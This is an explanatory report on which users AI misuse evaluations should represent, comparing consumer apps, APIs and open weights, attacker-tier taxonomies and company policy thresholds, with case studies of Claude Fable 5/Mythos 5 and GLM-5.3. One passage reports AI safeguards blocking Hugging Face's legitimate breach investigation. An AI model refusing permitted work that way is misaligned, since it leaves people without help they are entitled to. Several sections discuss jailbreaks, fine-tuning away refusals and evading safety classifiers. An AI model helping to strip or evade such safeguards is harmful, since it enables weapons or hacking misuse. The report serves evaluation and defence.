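# Which users should an AI misuse evaluation stand for? Open weights, APIs and consumer apps

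## What is an evaluation population, and why does it have to be defined?

An AI misuse evaluation measures how much an AI model could help someone do serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. AI companies and government institutes run many of these tests before a release, and companies use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. The models are mostly large language models, which produce text in reply to a user's text, called a prompt. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the answers are good. Developers also train models to turn down dangerous requests, and a reply that does this is called a refusal.

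Three users might want harmful help from the same model. A novice types questions into a chatbot, a consumer app in which the company controls everything around the model and can watch how people use it. A programmer uses an API, which lets software send requests to the model on the company's machines, and can try thousands of differently worded requests in a day. A funded team has downloaded the developer's published weights and runs the model on its own computers without outside monitoring.

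Whether a model is dangerous depends on who is using it. A consumer app may refuse a novice, or give a correct answer that the novice doesn't know how to put into practice. A programmer may well find a wording that gets past the refusals but not know enough biology to tell a good answer from a bad one. A team that can train the refusals away may also employ people who already know most of what the model could tell them.

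*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses the metaphor of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor. The ladder is the expertise, money, materials and staff the actor can draw on to get there. A model can add only some of the missing rungs. For example, it can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply a centrifuge. It therefore makes a large difference to someone who lacks only the rungs it can add, and little difference to someone who already has those rungs or who also lacks all the others.

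Misuse risk does not necessarily shrink as users' skill rises. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their lack of expertise and laboratory practice still limits them. An organised group can pool people and equipment to act on the same information. States may gain less relative to what they could already do, but a modest improvement may matter more in absolute terms when they have specialists and automated laboratories to use it.

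### Population, sample and simulated attacker

The evaluation population is the group of people, with particular skills, resources, time and access, that the testers intend a result to apply to. It differs from both the sample and the simulated attacker. The sample is the people or scripts they actually test. The simulated attacker is the skill and effort the testers put in themselves, or the role they assign to participants.

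A large trial at Amazon shows all three. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an unreleased model helped non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The population was people with a little relevant education. For biology, that meant at least one completed college-level course in a subject such as microbiology, and at most an unfinished undergraduate major or minor in the life sciences, or equivalent experience. The sample was 527 volunteers. The team invited more than 7,000 people and recruited through professors, student mailing lists and social media. The simulated attacker was a lone extremist with $7,500 to spend or, in the nuclear scenario, a black-market smuggler with $75,000. Each participant read a page about the attacker's life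 and motives, then wrote a plan in character.

Inferring how the population would perform from how volunteers perform can go wrong. A student who writes for six hours in a supervised session differs from an extremist in motive and patience, and has nothing to fear from the police. Gupta and colleagues allowed for some of this by reminding the expert graders that a real adversary might have weeks or months, and by asking them not to mark plans down for being in bullet points. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials, and heard that researchers cannot recruit the attackers they care about, so they have to use students, professionals or domain experts. The studies discussed in the interviews had a median of 110 participants, mostly people who were convenient to reach. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological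 laboratory* (2025) assumes that most such studies will use college students, who will probably be motivated and already familiar with AI systems.

The limits of a population also need to be justified. Gupta and colleagues left out people with no relevant training because they could not act on a model's instructions and would meet obstacles at every later stage. They left out people above the ceiling because most company safety policies focus on people a model would newly enable, and experts are already able. That is a fair reading of those policies, but it means the result doesn't cover trained biologists who might gain only a little from a model, even though a little might be enough. Their other argument, that experts would inflate the measured effect, is weaker because a comparison with a control group would have experts in both groups. The concern does apply to the trial's additional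 criteria, which rate the quality of model-assisted plans without comparing them with a control group's.

Labels such as "novice" are not precise enough to define a population. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, ask developers to state the type of actor behind each test. Their sample wording describes a "novice" threat as a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A member of that group could have a completed biology degree, which would have put them over the Amazon ceiling. Schemes that sort attackers into tiers are meant to define such labels more precisely.

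The population also has to be defined because average uplift depends on who is in the sample. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it, and a trial estimates it as the average score with the model minus the average score without. Suppose novices gain 20 points out of 100 and experts gain 2. A sample with equal numbers of each will show an uplift of 11, which is true of neither group. This is a good reason to report uplift separately for each kind of user, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends.

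*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) has a template for keeping claims within their evidence. It covers the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change and its uncertainty, the comparison and the period, and it ends with the point beyond which more evidence is needed. Applied to one finding of the Amazon trial, the template would replace the much broader claim "the model gives radiological uplift" with roughly this: among people with a little college training in a radiation-related subject, a session with the unreleased model improved written attack plans by at least a tenth of the scale on at least one expert rating, compared with using a search engine.

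### Capability and safeguards

Misuse evaluations include capability tests, which measure what someone could get out of the model, and safeguard tests, which measure whether the system, as released, prevents them from getting it. Safeguards are anything meant to stop misuse, including trained refusals, filters that block certain inputs or outputs, monitoring and account bans. Neither kind of test measures harm itself. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for automated tests, treats dangerous capability as a potential for harm, with actual harm also depending on the user's intent, the setting and any filtering of the model's output.

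A test that mixes the two questions is hard to interpret, since a low score can mean that the model does not know or that it refused. McCaslin and colleagues therefore think that developers should ideally test a model both with and without its safeguards. The unprotected version stands for the case where an attacker has got round them, for example with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The version with safeguards can still score higher, as it did in two chemical and biological tests of an OpenAI model, possibly because the training that produced the unprotected version had made it somewhat less capable. Testing a single unprotected version therefore does not guarantee that testers have found the most the model can do.

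Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools or further training. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen data, can add skills or remove refusals. The same model can score very differently depending on how much elicitation the testers do, so what they should measure depends on the population. If the population includes teams that can fine-tune, testers who only write prompts have measured too little of what the model can do. If it consists of novices using an app, testers should measure what a novice manages to extract and then use.

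The number of attempts an evaluation allows also reflects an assumption about who the attacker is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, asks whether testers should count a model as successful when one try in five works, or one in a hundred. Allowing a hundred tries suits an attacker with money and time, but it also assumes that the attacker can recognise the one good answer among ninety-nine bad ones, which in biology requires some knowledge of the subject.

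In a safeguard test, the population determines how hard the testers should try to get past the safeguards. A filter that stops a curious novice may fail against somebody who works on it for a month, and each result is correct for that kind of user. With downloaded weights this question mostly doesn't arise, because filters, monitoring and bans stay on the provider's machines. After its trial, Amazon retrained its model, updated its moderation system and tested again, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer crossed their thresholds. That result applies to people who use the model through Amazon, but it would not apply to somebody who had the weights and could run them without the moderation system.

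Testers who are less able than the population will underestimate both how much its members can extract from the model and how easily they can get past the safeguards. Testers who are far more able than novices will overestimate both for novices.

### Three ways of testing

In an automated test, a script gives the model questions or tasks and scores the results, with no human user. Zhang gives the example of the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions from PhD-level virologists about laboratory problems. It is easy to repeat and covers a wide range of problems. Its unstated user is someone who can describe a problem as a virologist would and then follow the answer without making a mistake. Some testers state who the user is. In *FUSE*, the population is non-experts who have ready-made attack templates.

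In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and probe the model for dangerous help. They can follow up on a partial answer and change their approach, which a script does badly. The method implicitly represents a user who is a specialist with paid time and colleagues to consult. The results depend heavily on the kind of specialist, since a team of virologists will find different things from a team of people who are good at jailbreaks. Red-teaming can show that the model can give a dangerous answer, but as Gupta and colleagues point out, it gives no stable basis for saying whether the model helps non-experts in general.

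A human uplift trial divides people, usually at random, into a group with the model and a group without it, and compares their performance. It is the only one of these methods that measures what the model adds to a person's ability. The trial implicitly treats the user as someone like its volunteers, who are cooperative, often students, and spend hours or days on the one route to harm that the researchers chose. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others.

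The choice of control group is a further assumption. In the Amazon trial, the control group had a search engine but no AI model, so the trial measured uplift over search. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. If an equally able model is already free to download, a new one could show large uplift over a search engine and add almost no marginal risk. The word "uplift" is also used inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that RAND, a research institute, applies it to any increase in human performance from AI access, while OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next. When laboratories also assume different attackers, each, as Zhang points out, measures change from a different baseline.

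### Skill with AI and knowledge of the field

"Skilled attacker" can mean someone skilled with AI, who can write good prompts, find jailbreaks, build software around a model or fine-tune it. It can also mean someone who knows the harmful field, such as microbiology or network intrusion. A person can have either kind of skill without the other, and Zhang works through a case of each.

The first case is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone in a shared university laboratory and has hardly used AI beyond consumer apps. The second is a group of five criminals who can build their own tools around a model but know little about their intended target. "Moderately capable" would describe both, but a test designed for one would give misleading results for the other. The researcher needs few facts from the model, so Zhang would use PhD-level participants to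 test whether it helps with planning. The criminals lack facts about their target, so a test of the model's knowledge, spread over several sessions, fits them better.

Participants' skill with AI can also distort the results of a biology trial. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a person who has never used generative AI will show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of practice. A low result may therefore reflect inexperience with chatbots, which is temporary. Another expert wanted studies to distinguish how well people do with AI today from how well they will do a few years after a launch, when they are better at using it. Later performance matters more for open weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them once users have improved.

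Testers sometimes combine the two kinds of skill unintentionally. If they give novices a model whose refusals they have already removed, they have done the part of the work that takes skill with AI. The trial then represents novices who have a capable helper or who have found such a helper's work online. How common these novices are depends on how easily jailbreaks and altered models spread from people who can make them to people who cannot.

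## What can a user do to a model through an app, an API or downloaded weights?

How a developer releases a model determines how much a user can change it. Zhang describes access as a spectrum from systems a company keeps for internal use to releases in which the weights, data and code are all public. The important boundary is where anyone can download the weights, because the developer can then no longer update filters, revoke access, watch for suspicious use or shut the model down.

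### What the user controls and what the provider keeps

In a consumer app, the user writes prompts, uploads files and can usually save a few preferences. The company writes the system instructions, which are given to the model before every conversation and tell it how to behave. It also chooses the tools the model can use, such as web search, and limits how many messages a person can send. It can review conversations, ban accounts and ask users who they are. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its privacy policy in 2026 so that it can require a photo of a government ID "in certain circumstances", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*.

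An API user writes the system instructions and can connect the model to any software. With a script, the user can try many wordings of a request or have the model work through a long task with nobody reading each step. The provider still runs the filters and monitoring, and sets rate limits on how many requests an account can send in a given time.

Repeated attempts cost little. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, as the most capable model it had made generally available, it charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments in which providers count text). At those prices, a thousand attempts, each with a thousand tokens of input and a thousand of output, would cost $60. Rate limits and the risk of a ban therefore probably hold back a persistent attacker more than the price does.

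With downloaded weights, the user controls everything in the two previous modes and can also retrain the model, edit it or merge it with another. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that safety training is the only protection that still applies after release, and a user can often remove it with a little fine-tuning. A developer can publish a separate filter with the weights. Anyone can switch it off, but it still prevents some accidental misuse and may deter unsophisticated users.

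The table compares these modes and divides open weights according to who runs the machines.

| | Consumer app | API | Open weights on another company's machines | Open weights on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | User | User | User | User |
| System instructions | Provider, apart from saved preferences | User | User | User |
| Number of attempts | Message limits | Rate limits and budget | Host's rate limits and budget | Limited only by hardware |
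| Attached tools | Those the provider offers | Any the user connects | Any the user connects | Any the user connects |
| Further training | None | Only if the provider sells it | Only if the host sells it | Any |
| Filters and monitoring | Provider | Provider | Host, if it chooses | None, unless the user adds them |
| Identity checks and bans | Provider | Provider | Host, if it chooses | None |
| Later fixes | Reach every user | Reach every user | Host decides | User decides |
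| Withdrawal | Possible | Possible | Possible on that host only | Impossible |

### Who gets in

Apps are free or cheap, run on any phone and require no technical skill. An API requires a means of payment and a little programming, which an AI coding assistant can now do for the user. Both require an account, which gives the provider some identifying details, such as an email address or a payment card. An attacker can give false details but has to find new ones after every ban.

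Downloading weights is free and can be close to anonymous, but running the largest models takes powerful hardware. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.AI released in August 2026, has 753 billion parameters, according to the model card for *GLM-5.3*. At two bytes each, a common precision, they take up about 1.5 terabytes. They have to be held in fast memory because the computer reads from them for every token it produces. Users can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, which makes its answers somewhat worse, but KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) still puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes, or a little over two bits per parameter. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes, so a user would need seven. Fine-tuning usually takes more memory.

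Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from frontier open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. They also warn that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download and run. These two claims are in tension for the largest models, because the stripped copy is as big as the original and ordinary users can't run either one.

Third-party hosting removes the barrier because the host runs open-weight models on its own machines and sells access to them. The user needs no hardware and no more skill than any other API customer. If a host agrees to run a stripped copy, its customers don't need to know how to strip one. Featherless' *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the model at $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output. If those prices are also per million tokens, the thousand attempts that cost $60 on Fable 5 would cost $5.80.

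A host can filter, monitor and ban just as a developer can. Tse and colleagues see hosts and download platforms as the main places left for identity checks and monitoring. But customers can move to a host that checks less. A user can also rent computers by the hour and load the weights onto them, though this takes more skill. The rental company knows who is paying but usually doesn't see the prompts.

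"Open-weight user" therefore covers very different people. Evaluators who assume that all of them can fine-tune will overestimate what most users of hosted models can do. It is also wrong to assume that hardware requirements exclude novices, because novices can use the models through a host.

### Hosted fine-tuning, vetted access and stolen keys

In hosted fine-tuning, a customer sends training examples to the provider, which trains a private copy of the model on them and runs it for that customer. The customer never holds the weights, and the provider can inspect the examples, monitor the copy's outputs and delete the copy. Tse and colleagues warn that customers can still use such services to override a hosted model's safety training. Customers can also weaken that training by accident, since harmless and widely used training data sometimes has that effect. If a company sells fine-tuning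 but tests only its standard API, its tests leave out the customers who use an altered model.

Under vetted access, a provider lifts some safeguards for people or organisations it has checked. This makes the evaluation population smaller but more skilled, since the provider is choosing professionals. In June 2026, Anthropic was planning a programme to give researchers at life-science organisations a model without its biology and chemistry safeguards. The radicalised microbiologist at a university laboratory in one of Zhang's examples might well qualify. Vetting keeps out novices and strangers far better than it keeps out insiders, so a test for this route should assume the user already has expert knowledge.

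Strict safeguards also block requests from people with good reasons to ask. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, was investigating a break-in when the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.AI.

An API key is a string of characters that tells the provider which account to bill. Someone who steals one uses the model as that customer, at the customer's expense and with any special permissions the customer has. Identity checks don't stop the thief, because the real customer has already passed them, and a ban falls on the victim. The thief still faces the provider's filters and monitoring, and a sudden change in the account's requests may reveal the theft. A key to a vetted account would be worth far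 more to a thief, because some filters would already be off.

Tse and colleagues also list controlled download, in which a developer gives the weights only to approved users. Each of those users has a file that can be copied, and one leak would turn the release into an ordinary open one.

### Mythos and Fable: one model with different safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of companies that defend computer networks or provide critical software, because the model was unusually good at hacking. On 9 June the company launched two successors, Claude Mythos 5 for the same group and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

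Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in the safeguards around the model. Fable 5 runs with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or about copying the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic found that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5. The planned biology programme would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

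Anthropic had thus defined three evaluation populations for one set of weights: the general public, selected cyber defenders and selected biologists. A test of what the model can do without safeguards applies to all three, but each group needs its own safeguard test. Anthropic reports that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks. The testers did not try to evade the safeguards, and they set the system to block flagged requests rather than pass them to Opus 4.8. The result therefore applies to a user who asks openly and gets no answer. In real use, Opus 4.8 would answer the flagged requests, and a determined user would try to get round the classifiers. Anthropic tested evasion separately, including through a public reward programme that ran to more than 1,000 hours.

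The company does not expect to prevent every jailbreak. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. This requires seeing what users are doing, so the company began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms.

Anthropic was also still adjusting the safeguards after launch. Within days, following complaints about hidden downgrades, it told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguards on requests about developing frontier AI visible and that flagged API requests would return a reason for the refusal. These reasons help honest customers, but someone using a script to try thousands of wordings can now also see why each one failed.

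Anthropic continued the split in September, when it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports.

### GLM-5.3: from selected partners to everyone in two weeks

On 14 August 2026 Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On CyberGym, a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, the company measured 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Fable 5. GLM-5.3 was clearly worse than Fable 5 at turning flaws into working attacks, so an attacker using GLM-5.3 would need more skill of their own for that step.

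Z.AI first gave access to selected security partners in controlled environments and then, according to Tse and colleagues, to paying API customers. Their framework presents the release as an example of choosing the right channel. Z.AI staff helped write the framework, so this is partly the company's account of its own conduct. The files appeared on Hugging Face on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, and Z.AI announced the release on the evening of 28 August.

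Within about two weeks, the population an evaluation had to stand for grew from a handful of chosen firms to anyone. Staging a release gives defenders a head start. Z.AI used the time for further safety tests and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and it claimed that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws. But two weeks is a short time for volunteer maintainers to write fixes and for everyone else to install them. The partners' experience is also weak evidence of how the public would use the model, because the partners were cooperative professionals in a controlled environment and had no reason to retrain it for crime.

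The licence does little to narrow that population. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that a security review is required only for organisations that have more than $10 billion in annual revenue and offer the model to others as a service. Smaller hosts and anyone who runs the model privately need no review, and an attacker could ignore the licence.

The model's Hugging Face page later listed about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. The download count is a poor measure of how many people used the model, since one team may download the files many times and one host may serve thousands of customers from a single copy. It also doesn't show what anyone did with the model. Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged it would not be able to control how people changed or used it.

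OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI sells competing closed models, so it has a commercial interest in that view. Whether he is right depends largely on marginal risk, meaning how much these models add to what attackers could already do with others.

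### Why published weights cannot be withdrawn

A provider can close a hosted model to a group of users after release. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to them for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the concern was about the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

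A provider can exclude a group of users only if it can tell who belongs to it. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Even widespread ID checks might not have solved this, since a driver's licence usually doesn't show nationality.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. A group of American organisations had already regained Mythos 5 under a separate approval. The safeguards also changed, and RANE (2026) notes that Fable 5 would now pass some routine coding and debugging tasks to Opus 4.8. In under a month, everyone had lost access to Fable 5 and then regained it with different limits on what they could do.

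Nobody could have given such an order for GLM-5.3 after Z.AI released its weights. Z.AI could have deleted the files from its own page, but the copies on other people's machines would have kept working. It could publish a safer version, but Tse and colleagues point out that a fix to an open-weight model only helps if the people running it choose to install it. They advise that if a developer decides after release that an open model is too dangerous, others have to respond, such as the platforms that host copies.

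An evaluation of published weights therefore also has to cover people who will use them years later, with cheaper hardware, better fine-tuning methods and better software for connecting models to tools. Z.AI's own models are an example of how much further training can add. The weights of GLM-5.2 went up on Hugging Face on 16 June 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model, and Z.AI attributes all of its gains to further training. In about two months, that training raised the score on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks on real vulnerabilities, from 24.4 to 54.4. Most people who downloaded GLM-5.2 could not have done this, because they lack Z.AI's specialist staff, training data and computing power. But a prompt-only test of GLM-5.2 in June would have missed most of what a capable team could get out of the same base model by August.

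The risk from an old release can also fall over time. As better models become free to download, attackers have less reason to use the old one, and defenders may have fixed many of the flaws it can find. Its marginal risk depends on whether, when used with later tools, it still offers something that newer models don't. A developer has to guess at this before publishing the weights, whereas a provider hosting a model can test it again and change its mind.

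Even after a hosted model is withdrawn, users keep the answers they already have. Competitors may have used the model's answers to train their own models (distillation), and Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to do this with Claude. People who lose access can also switch to an open model of similar ability. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 one day after the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. GLM-5.2's licence had no regional limits.

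## How are attackers sorted into tiers, and which tiers do companies test for?

AI companies have borrowed some of their language for attackers from computer security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, sorts the groups that might try to steal a model's weights into five levels of operational capacity. In Zhang's summary, the levels are (1) amateur attempts, (2) professional opportunists, (3) cybercrime syndicates and insiders, (4) standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, and (5) the highest-priority operations of the most capable institutions. Each level covers headcount, knowledge, equipment, money and time. Level two, for example, is one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment.

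RAND wrote these levels for attackers trying to steal model weights, which takes skill at breaking into networks. Misusing a model may take laboratory skill instead, so a virologist who can't hack would rank as an amateur on RAND's scale.

The difference affects what companies protect against. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) assumes a stronger attacker in its security planning than in its CBRN weapons threshold, which concerns help to "low to medium resourced actors". The company reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model are probably less able to steal it than RAND's level-three groups. It therefore recommends security a little above the RAND security level that matches level-two attackers, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

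Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a similar argument in its list of past changes. In May 2025 the company stopped requiring one of its security standards to hold against sophisticated insiders. Its biological threat model involved many people using an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought was more likely to result from a jailbreak that works on almost any request than from theft. Nobody needs to steal open weights, so RAND's levels don't help separate people who can get the model from people who can't.

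### Six attributes instead of one scale

Most other frameworks in computer security start from what attackers have already done. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain splits a network attack into seven stages, and MITRE ATT&CK catalogues methods from real incidents. Zhang thinks these work well for investigating past attacks, but a developer about to release a model has to think about people who have not acted yet. Zhang's taxonomy therefore describes what a possible attacker knows and has, using six attributes with four or five tiers each.

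| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Writes prompts in existing products | Runs their own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Changes the weights directly | Invents new methods |
| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Knows concepts, can follow protocols | Some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Carries out and troubleshoots work alone | Intuitive mastery |
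| Organisation | 1 to 4 people doing everything | About 4 to 12, informal leadership | 12 to 30, defined roles | 30 to 100, central command | 100 or more, institutional memory |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Restricted resources that someone else controls | Their own purpose-built facilities | Large, sustained facilities | (no fifth tier) |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
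| Time | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

A profile is one tier from each row, or a range of tiers where the tester is unsure. The rows allow 12,500 combinations, and Zhang does not rank them by danger. A developer still has to decide which combinations matter, but then has to record the choice in a form that others can compare.

The evidence behind the boundaries is uneven. For organisation, Zhang mainly uses Kilberg's 2012 model of how terrorist groups are structured, which Kilberg applied to 254 real cases. For domain knowledge, Zhang draws on research into how people become skilled, particularly research on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written instructions don't convey. In a 2014 history of weapons programmes, Ouagrham-Gormley identifies a lack of tacit knowledge as one of their main obstacles. This is a good reason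 to separate someone who can follow a protocol from someone who can fix it when it fails.

The money tiers are based on what past attackers spent. In Oftedal's 2015 analysis of forty terrorist plots in western Europe, nearly all fell into the lowest two tiers. But Zhang's two examples for the second tier, an attempt to bomb German trains in 2006 and the "underwear bomber" attack of 2009, both failed, so past spending is a poor guide to the cost of a successful attack.

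The lowest money tier also covers a lot of AI use. At Fable 5's launch prices, $1,000 would pay for more than 16,000 attempts, each using 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. How much an attacker spends on a model can matter a good deal, both within that tier and above it. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, in which success on hacking tasks rose with the token budget. Earlier evaluations with small budgets had therefore underestimated what a model could do for an attacker willing to pay.

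For time, Zhang uses 272 American terrorism cases in which researchers could reconstruct the planning. About a quarter took 20 days or less and about a quarter took 286 days or more, so the top tier includes both seven-month and three-year plots. The hacking figures come from the security company Mandiant, which measures how long intruders are inside a network before somebody detects them. The median in 2025 was 14 days. This measure leaves out preparation before the break-in, and it depends on the victim's alertness as well as the attacker's patience. Zhang treats both datasets as rough proxies.

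The row on technical sophistication matters most for access modes. Zhang calls its tiers roughly cumulative and places running one's own model below building software around one, but a programmer can build elaborate tools on an API without ever having run a model. A person in the lowest tier can also use a model whose refusals someone in the fourth tier has removed, if a host offers it. The tiers describe what people can do themselves, so a tester also needs to know what others have already done for them.

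### Two profiles and what they change

Zhang scores the radicalised microbiologist and the five-person criminal group on all six attributes.

| Attribute | Lone graduate researcher | Criminal group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | 2 | 3 |
| Prior domain knowledge | 3 | 2 |
| Organisation | 1 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | 2 | 3 |
| Money | 1 | 3 |
| Time | 4 | 2 |

The average is 2.2 for the researcher and 2.5 for the group, so a single scale would place them close together, even though the researcher has months but less than $1,000, while the group has at least $50,000 but wants results within a week.

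Zhang also advises how each attribute should shape a test, and this advice leads to two quite different designs. For the researcher, testers would supply the steps that a trained microbiologist can do alone, so that failing one of them doesn't hide the model's help with harder steps. One person would work with the model over a long period on a small budget, mostly on planning and logistics. For the criminals, several people would divide the work, as a real group would, and share a much larger budget over a few days. Testers would measure whether the model speeds up research on the target and lets the group use attack methods that would otherwise need more expertise. Both designs should give participants time to get used to the setting, since a real attacker would not spend the whole operation learning the tools.

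The researcher's score for technical sophistication does not match the description. Zhang writes that this person has "minimal experience with AI systems beyond the basic consumer interfaces", which is tier 1, but the score is 2, which means someone who can run their own copy of a model. This one-tier difference matters a lot because a researcher who uses only a consumer app faces the provider's filters, monitoring and bans, so a developer can learn a lot from testing those safeguards. None of them apply if the researcher can run downloaded weights, although a budget under $1,000 would limit that person to smaller models or to a host.

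Two of the criminal group's scores are also higher than the text supports. Zhang describes its skill with AI as "intermediate", the name of tier 2, but scores it 3. The group rents its infrastructure, while tier 3 is for attackers who own and control theirs, and Zhang lists commercially available computing under tier 1.

The suggested participants may also be too skilled. Zhang suggests that people with PhDs or postdoctoral researchers represent the lone researcher, whose domain knowledge is in tier 3. But a postdoctoral researcher can usually carry out and troubleshoot laboratory work alone, which is tier 4. A test with these participants might therefore understate how much the model would help the lone researcher.

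If Zhang, who created the tiers, can misapply them, two companies scoring the same attacker will probably disagree too. Zhang checked the taxonomy against thirteen published criteria, such as being concise and having no duplicate categories, but none of them covers agreement between scorers. Researchers could easily test this by giving several people the same written description and comparing their scores.

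### The attackers in company policies

In a frontier safety policy, a company explains which dangerous capabilities it looks for and what it will do if a model has them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Zhang collected every description of a threat actor for CBRN weapons and hacking in those twelve policies as they stood on 21 April 2026. Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI described none.

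Some of the wording has changed since then. Anthropic revised its weapons threshold in May and has published a newer version of its policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The table uses these newer documents and Google DeepMind's April 2026 version. The other wording comes from Zhang's survey, which uses Meta's policy from April 2026, Microsoft's, Amazon's and G42's from February 2025, and Magic's from July 2024.

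| Company | Attacker in weapons thresholds | Attacker in hacking thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lower: a "novice" with a basic relevant technical background. Higher: an expert | None in its own policy; "small organizations" in the legal document |
| Anthropic | Lower: people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Higher: a well-resourced team | None in the April 2026 survey |
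| Google DeepMind | Low to medium resourced actors at both levels | None |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill; a well-resourced group with high skill | None, but work that would take expert teams a month or more |
| Microsoft | Medium-skilled people, such as those with a science education; experts with PhD-level education | Low-skilled and low-to-medium-skilled actors; a well-resourced expert |
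| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | Someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | "Even a determined actor" |
| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |

Companies would classify a person with a bachelor's degree in biology differently. Anthropic's lower threshold covers this person, OpenAI would probably call them a novice, and Microsoft would call them medium-skilled. Amazon's policy would probably count them as a non-expert, but its large trial excluded anyone who had finished a life-science degree. The trial also excluded people with no relevant training, who are certainly not subject-matter experts, so Amazon tested a much narrower population than its policy describes.

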